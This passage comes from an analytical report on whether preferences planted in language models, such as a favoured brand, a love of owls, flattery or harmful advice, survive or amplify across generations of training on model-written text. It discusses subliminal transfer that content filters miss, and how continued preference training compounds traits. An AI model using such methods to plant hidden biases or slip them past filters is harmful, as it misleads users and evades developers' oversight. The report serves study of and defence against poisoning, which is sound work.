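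Cho and colleagues say that the bias transfers across model architectures. However, the teacher and student usually came from the same model family, so the results show that the effect occurs within several families but not that it passes easily between them.

The larger effect of stories could also mean that hints of the stereotype survived the filters in the plots and characters. Feng and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment by Draganov and colleagues. A teacher that favoured, say, the United Kingdom answered ordinary instructions, and filters removed every answer that seemed to refer to the country. The preference still passed to students, even those from other model families. Later work found subtle traces of it that human readers and language models could often recognise.

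### What a content filter can and cannot remove

A content filter can remove open recommendations if the developer knows which ones to look for. Like the fact-check described earlier, it would also remove genuine minority answers. If it removed 90% of the answers on the planted side in Example A, that side's share would fall from 6% to about 0.6%, well below the human level. Removing every answer on the subject would avoid favouring either side, and the next model would keep whatever preference it started with.

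Such a filter cannot remove a preference spread across the frequencies of harmless words or numbers, because no single sample expresses it. Filters that estimate each sample's influence on the student can also fail. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), most methods correctly identified the most influential tokens, but training on the least influential tokens sometimes produced as much subliminal learning as training on a random selection. Cho and colleagues suggest screening the data with a statistical score based on how system prompts change a model's probabilities, but the score only partially detected the contamination.

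Filtering the text is even less effective when the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues removed animal references from the training text and still found that a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. When the student learned from only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, excluding animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer, though some remained when teacher and student shared a base model.

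A developer who doesn't know which preference was planted can still weaken subliminal learning by generating the training text with a model whose base differs from the student's. This would not remove subtle references to the preference, which can influence even students from other model families.

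## Experiments that plant a trait and follow it through generations

Two experiments from 2026 come closest to showing what happens to a planted preference over many generations. Roe and colleagues planted conspicuous attitudes in chat models and trained each new model on the previous one's output. Vo and colleagues planted a preference for owls and passed it on through sequences of numbers. Both groups planted traits far stronger than a four-point excess, and neither added human text to the training data of later generations.

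### Seven traits and three training methods

Roe and colleagues chose seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, flattery, contempt for humanity, giving harmful advice, and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. To plant a trait, they trained a Qwen3 or Llama 3 model on a small set of model-written examples that expressed it. That model then generated the training data for the next cycle.

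The experiments used three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, here responses to requests for advice about work, health and other everyday problems. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it imitates free-form documents that its predecessor wrote from neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition". Of the three methods, this is the closest to pretraining on web text, though on a far smaller scale. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer supplies two answers to each prompt and trains the model to favour one over the other. In the first two methods, every cycle normally restarted from the same initial model.

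GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, judged the answers to 12 test prompts per trait, scoring them from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait and again for coherence. A run counted as amplification if the trait score rose by at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later. This threshold keeps random variation from being counted as growth, but it also misses small changes. Suppose the judge gave every planted answer in Example A a score of 100 and every other answer a score of 1. The share of planted answers would have to rise from 6% to about 21% before the run counted as amplification. This figure and the other worked figures for Examples A and B below are new calculations. A seeded model that already scored above 85 could not meet the threshold, because scores stop at 100.

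The experiment on pessimism about Nvidia measured general caution, although the trait sounds like the one closest to a commercial preference. None of its 12 test prompts mentions Nvidia or shares. They are about matters such as a noisy car, a forgotten houseplant or whether to buy a house, and the judge gave credit for caution of any kind. Roe and colleagues designed the test this way because they thought pessimism about one company was too narrow to plausibly last for many cycles. Their results therefore don't show what happens to a narrow preference.

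### Mostly erosion or maintenance

With supervised fine-tuning, most traits weakened or held steady, and the outcome depended heavily on the amount of data. In Qwen3-4B, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers planted it with 24 seed examples and generated 30 or 40 new ones per cycle, but with 26 seed examples its score fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets gave steadier results. Bliss stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 generated examples per cycle, and with enough seed examples it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

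Chance in small samples can explain part of this contrast. If 6% of a model's answers express a trait, a sample of 30 answers misses it 16% of the time, and the trait's share of the sample has a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. Larger samples reduce this variation and, as in the theory of Bayesian learners, weaken the initial model's influence on each restarted generation. Neither effect explains why two extra seed examples would turn growth into decline. That reversal looks more like a difference between individual training runs.

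In their experiments with documents, Roe and colleagues tested bliss, harmful advice and pessimism about Nvidia in four models with between one and 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for harmful advice. The clearest cases were in Qwen3-32B with 30 generated documents per cycle, but the same traits held steady or weakened with 50.

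If growth depends on such small samples, it is unlikely to arise in pretraining. But the rate of 12 in 270, about 4%, is not the probability that a trait will grow in another system, because the researchers chose which models, traits and dataset sizes to test, and a developer's training setup might lie far outside that range.

### Why most replications failed

Roe and colleagues then took settings in which a trait had grown under supervised fine-tuning and repeated them with new random seeds. In half of the repeats, they kept the original model with the planted trait and used new seeds only for the later cycles. In the other half, they also planted the trait again. The table gives the number of repeats that amplified the trait.

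| Trait | Same seeded model | Trait planted again |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Flattery | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

We should expect some of these failures. The researchers repeated only settings that had crossed the threshold once, and a rule that takes the highest of several noisy scores will sometimes flag a run by chance. Hopelessness accounted for 36 of the 43 successes, and the other four traits grew again in only 7 of 110 repeats.

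The single success in 170 in the last column reflects unreliable planting as well as the rarity of growth. The researchers had searched for the smallest sets of seed examples that pushed the score past certain levels, and only a few examples separated one level from the next. For hopelessness, 14 examples were enough to pass a score of 5, 16 to pass 40, and 18 to pass 80. With a new random seed, the model often failed to acquire the trait, so there was nothing to amplify. The repeats that kept the seeded model are a better guide to what happens once a trait is established.

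### Growth at the expense of coherence

When a trait did grow under supervised or document fine-tuning, the text usually deteriorated. One superstitiously optimistic model came to answer mostly in lucky emojis, and GPT-4o-mini gave these answers close to the maximum score for the trait. Hopeless versions of Llama-3.3-70B repeated apologies, while those of Qwen3-4B echoed the prompt or repeated single tokens. The score may therefore rise because the lineage has converged on a few outputs associated with the trait, as in late collapse, rather than because the attitude has strengthened.

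Roe and colleagues see this trade-off as a natural deterrent, since an incoherent model is of little use. Their results on flattery are a partial exception, because the most flattering models wrote formulaic but fluent sentences praising plans to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils.

The deterrent would also be weak for the kind of preference in Example B. An extreme mystical tone crowds out the rest of an answer, but a model can recommend one brand instead of another without writing any worse. The planted brand could rise from 14% to 50% of recommendations while the text remained ordinary.

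### Preference training that compounds

DPO produced growth much more reliably. Suppose a prompt has a chosen answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻. The training procedure minimises

−ln σ(β[ln(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − ln(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))]),

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the model from which the round started, and σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)). Minimising this expression makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

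Roe and colleagues imagined users who always prefer the most recent model. For each training pair, they took the chosen answer from the previous cycle's model and the rejected answer from the initial model. In each cycle, they trained the previous cycle's model further on 40 to 160 of these pairs. In Qwen3-4B, bliss and superstitious optimism rose strongly, contempt for humanity rose moderately, and harmful advice hardly changed. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter in the example the researchers examined. In the optimism runs, the number of plausible next words initially increased along with the trait, which is evidence against collapse onto a single output.

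Scores for bliss and optimism also started near the initial model's level after planting, then rose over the following cycles. This is the experiments' most relevant result for a slight preference, because it shows that a difference too small for the test to detect can grow. However, the answers used for planting expressed the trait at full strength, so the initial change may have been small in every answer instead of large in a few.

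A simplified calculation shows why restarting matters. Let *x* be the logarithm of the planted answer's odds in the current model divided by its odds in the initial model. Suppose that one round of training shifts the log-odds by a fraction η of the gap between the sources of the chosen and rejected answers. That gap is *x*. If each round continues from the previous model, the shift adds to what is already there:

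*x*ⱼ = (1 + η)*x*ⱼ₋₁.

If each round restarts from the initial model, only the new shift remains:

*x*ⱼ = η*x*ⱼ₋₁.

For any η between 0 and 1, the preference grows in the lineage that continues and fades in the one that restarts. The table uses η = 0.2 and treats the human share as the initial model's share.

| Rounds of DPO | Example A, continued | Example A, restarted | Example B, continued | Example B, restarted |
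|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 6% | 14% | 14% |
| 1 | 7.4% | 2.5% | 14.9% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 26% | 2.0% | 22% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 96% | 2.0% | 54% | 10.0% |

The view in Example A grows faster because planting tripled its share, and DPO responds to ratios. Sharpening instead removes that view because its rival is more common.

When Roe and colleagues restarted every cycle from the initial model, traits mostly stopped growing. The exception was training with a constant learning rate and a large set of pairs, where the score stopped rising after the second cycle. The simplified calculation also implies that heavier training should be riskier, since it raises η, but it does not explain why the score stopped rising. If training fully minimised the loss, η would equal 1/β, which is at least 2.5 for every β the researchers tried. Even a restarted lineage would then amplify the trait, so restarting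 protects a lineage only while each round of preference training is light.

Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual post-training, but their additional tests suggest a narrower cause, continual training with DPO. When they trained one model continually on its own documents, no trait grew noticeably. Whether cycles restarted or continued also made little difference to hopelessness under supervised fine-tuning. A model already fits its own unaltered samples on average, so training it to imitate them doesn't push it consistently in any direction. DPO does, because it rewards whatever distinguishes the latest model from an earlier one. Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles earlier.

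The design therefore builds selection for the trait into the data. In the theory of curation, an answer spreads if users like it, but in this experiment it spreads because the latest model gives it more often than the initial model, whether or not users like it. Real users with no opinion about car brands who compared two drafts from the same model would not give a planted brand this advantage. A developer who routinely treated the newest model's answers as better than an old model's would reproduce the experiment's conditions.

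### An owl preference passed through numbers

Vo and colleagues asked how long a trait lasts when the training text never mentions it. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 question-and-answer pairs each, all praising owls. Each copy then continued 30,000 sequences of random numbers, and a filter kept outputs containing only digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the base model on the remaining outputs, used it to generate training sequences for the next copy, and repeated this up to generation ten.

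The researchers measured the preference with 20 questions that invite a model to choose an animal, such as which species a podcast should cover. Each model in the lineages answered every question three times, and a keyword search counted the answers that mentioned an owl. A human annotator checked 340 answers and agreed with the search on all of them.

| Model | Answers that mention an owl |
|---|---|
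| Base model | 0 of 300 |
| Three planted models | 180 of 180 (100%) |
| Generation 1 | 100 of 180 (55.6%) |
| Generation 10 | 38 of 180 (21.1%) |

The largest drop came at the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, each generation kept on average about 90% of the previous generation's rate. The losses seemed to slow, from about 14% per step between generations one and five to about 7% between generations five and ten.

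The trait erodes, but slowly for one that no sentence in the training data expresses, and the decline could stop before reaching zero. Vo and colleagues fitted one curve that decays to zero, passing about 3% at generation 30, and another that levels off at 23%. The second fitted slightly better, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between the two using ten generations, each dependent on the last.

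### When the prompt hides the preference

The students had trained under Qwen's default system prompt. When the researchers replaced it with an empty one, the generation-ten models did not mention owls in any of 180 answers. The planted models still mentioned owls in 75–87% of their answers, so the test could detect the preference under the empty prompt. With a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, the generation-ten models mentioned owls in 3 of 180 answers.

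Vo and colleagues examined the models' internal activations to find out whether the preference had disappeared or merely stopped showing. They measured how far, and in which direction, training on owls had moved the planted models from the base model, then how far each student had moved in the same direction. For each lineage, they took the direction from the planted models of the other two, so that no lineage was compared with itself. At generation ten, the students still showed about 58% of the planted models' displacement under the default prompt. With the empty prompt, the signal fell to about 30% of that level but stayed positive on every question.

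A positive signal is weak evidence by itself. A direction built only from questions about dolphins also gave positive values, and so did the owl direction in a lineage that had never passed on the preference. The researchers therefore ran a more direct test, adding the difference between a generation-ten student and the base model to the base model's activations while it wrote. The base model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers under the empty prompt, although the students themselves had never mentioned them under that prompt. The same procedure produced no mentions of owls when the difference came from a model in either of the two comparison lineages described below. The students evidently retained the preference but expressed it mainly under the prompt they had trained with.

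The sampling settings can also hide a preference. During testing, the software used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 80%. The majority answer in Example A would pass that threshold on its own, so a test with these settings would not show the planted view, however many answers the researchers collected.

### The comparison lineages and the chosen seeds

One comparison lineage started from an untouched copy of the base model and otherwise followed the same procedure for two generations. It barely moved in the owl direction, so training on number sequences alone does not produce the signal.

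The other lineage began with a planted model that passed every owl test but wrote mostly words when the researchers asked it for numbers. The filter kept only 444 sequences, 1.48% of its outputs. The preference did not reach the model's students, and Vo and colleagues call the lineage extinguished.

To test whether the small dataset had caused the failure, they drew three samples of 444 sequences from one of the successful lineages. Students trained on these samples mentioned owls in 3.9% of their answers, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on the full set. These tests used an older list of questions, on which the base model scored 2.5%. The small dataset therefore explained most of the failure, which is consistent with the importance of dataset size in Roe and colleagues' results.

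One lineage lost the owl preference, and the three that kept it do not show how often a randomly seeded lineage would succeed. The researchers fixed one of the three seeds in advance but chose the other two because the filter kept so much of their output. Among eight planted models that differed only in their random seed, the filter kept between 1.5% and 96.5% of the number sequences, even though all eight models mentioned owls in every test answer. Choosing seeds this way probably did not inflate the rate of owl answers among successful lineages, since the lineage from the fixed seed ended with owls in 12 of 60 answers and the other two with 11 and 15.

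In two further variants, Vo and colleagues gave the planted model about four times as many trainable parameters. These models put owls into 83% and 72% of the outputs that should have contained only numbers. The filter discarded those outputs, and the students mentioned owls in at most 1.7% of their answers. A planted model can thus express its preference so often that less of it gets past a filter.

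### Why a political slant grew in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues tracked a slant that GPT-2 already had, and the right-leaning share of its articles rose from 53.7% to 67.6% over six generations. The table lists that study alongside the other multi-generation experiments.

| Study | Trait | Level in the original model | Training set per generation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning | Seven planted attitudes | 2 to 23 out of 100 for hopelessness and flattery | 30 to 1,000 answers | Mostly erosion or maintenance |
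| Roe and colleagues, continued DPO | Four planted attitudes | Varies by trait | 40 to 160 pairs of answers | Growth in most settings for some traits |
| Vo and colleagues | Planted preference for owls | 0 of 300 answers | About 20,000 to 29,000 number sequences | Slow erosion |
| Wang and colleagues | Existing right-leaning slant | 46.8% of articles | 1,518 articles | Growth, then a plateau |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Existing gender gap in recognising professions | 10.32 on their scale | 27,752 biographies | Growth, mostly in the first round if training restarted |

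The two studies disagree partly over what counts as amplification. The GPT-2 slant peaked 13.9 points above its generation 0 level, which would not have counted under the 15-point threshold that Roe and colleagues used. In the version that started from centrist articles only, the centrist share rose by 15.3 points, just enough to count. The comparison is inexact because Roe and colleagues scored the strength of a trait, while the GPT-2 study measured a share of articles. Still, the studies differ less in the size of their effects than in how they describe them.

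The number of lineages also matters. Wang and colleagues trained 66 versions of GPT-2 in six lineages of eleven models, apparently one lineage per condition. The failed replications by Roe and colleagues show that a single rising curve is weak evidence.

Software can also create growth that looks systematic. *Break Step* describes a common server program that, when given one seed, uses the same random draws for every request in a batch. If the developer keeps that seed, the same draws return in every generation. Training makes the tokens they selected more probable, so the repeated draws then select those tokens by a wider margin. In two small models, text stayed varied through the third generation when the researchers changed the seed each time or gave each request its own. When they repeated the shared seed in the smaller model, a single phrase eventually filled every sample, and it still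 opened 46% of samples after they switched to separate seeds for testing. In the political study, GPT-2 always chose the most probable continuation, which could similarly reinforce tokens that were favored early on.

Another possible reason is that GPT-2 leaned right before the experiment, whereas the base model in the owl study never mentioned owls. If every generation returns towards its original leanings, a slant the model already had should last or grow, and a new one should fade. The other experiments give this idea mixed support. The gender gap that Proskurina and colleagues measured was also an existing bias, and it widened even though their software sampled at random. But among the traits that Roe and colleagues studied, growth recurred far more often for hopelessness, which was almost absent from the initial models, than for flattery, which was already fairly common.

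In both studies of existing bias, the bias had already increased before any training on synthetic text. Fine-tuning on human articles raised GPT-2's right-leaning share by about seven points, and fine-tuning on human biographies widened the gender gap from 10.32 to 13.18. Comparing later models with the original would wrongly count these increases as effects of recursive training.

The quality of the text also complicates the comparison. In one example from Wang and colleagues, generation 0 rewrites an article about immigration by repeating that Donald Trump "is not retreating on the deportation force". Their classifier labelled the result centrist with a probability above 99%. A label on such repetitive text is weak evidence of a political view, just as a string of emojis is weak evidence of optimism.

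Researchers could separate the effect of sharpening from that of the model's original leanings by repeating the GPT-2 study with ordinary random sampling and several seeds, and planting a left-leaning slant in some lineages. The planted slant should fade if the original leanings are responsible, whereas whichever side starts with the larger share should grow if sharpening is responsible.

### From small fine-tuning sets to web-scale pretraining

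The planted traits were much easier to follow than a slight preference would be. The owl models mentioned owls in every test answer, and attitudes such as bliss can show up in a reply on almost any subject. In Example A, 94% of the answers in every generation would argue for the other side, and most of the corpus would concern other questions. These differences suggest that the experiments overstate how well a slight preference would survive.

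Other features of these experiments make a trait easier to lose. A training set of 30 answers is much more likely to lose or distort a trait by chance than a web corpus with 10,000 relevant documents. Restarting from a clean model also helps erase a trait that exists only in the latest text, whereas a preference planted in the pretraining data would return with every restart.

Pretraining from scratch also differs because successive models do not have to share their initial parameters. Vo and colleagues did not test a lineage of this kind. Tang and colleagues found that a preference can still pass through numbers between models with different initial parameters in a single step. They also found that some training checkpoints passed on preferences well but acquired them poorly, while others did the reverse. A chain would need models that do both well. Shared initial parameters matter much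 less when the text states the preference openly, since a new model can learn a recommendation directly from the text.

The preference-training experiments are harder to dismiss on grounds of scale, because developers do apply such training to finished models, often with small datasets. Their doubtful assumption is that the newest model's answers are always preferred.

Nobody has yet followed an excess of a few points through repeated pretraining on mixed human and synthetic text. Such an experiment would need more than the three lineages that Vo and colleagues ran. Suppose each generation learns from 1,000 relevant answers, and the researchers measure each model with 1,000 answers. After ten generations, drift alone would spread the shares in Example A by about 2.4 points. The researchers would need about 17 planted and 17 unplanted lineages to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a surviving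 excess of four points from one of two.
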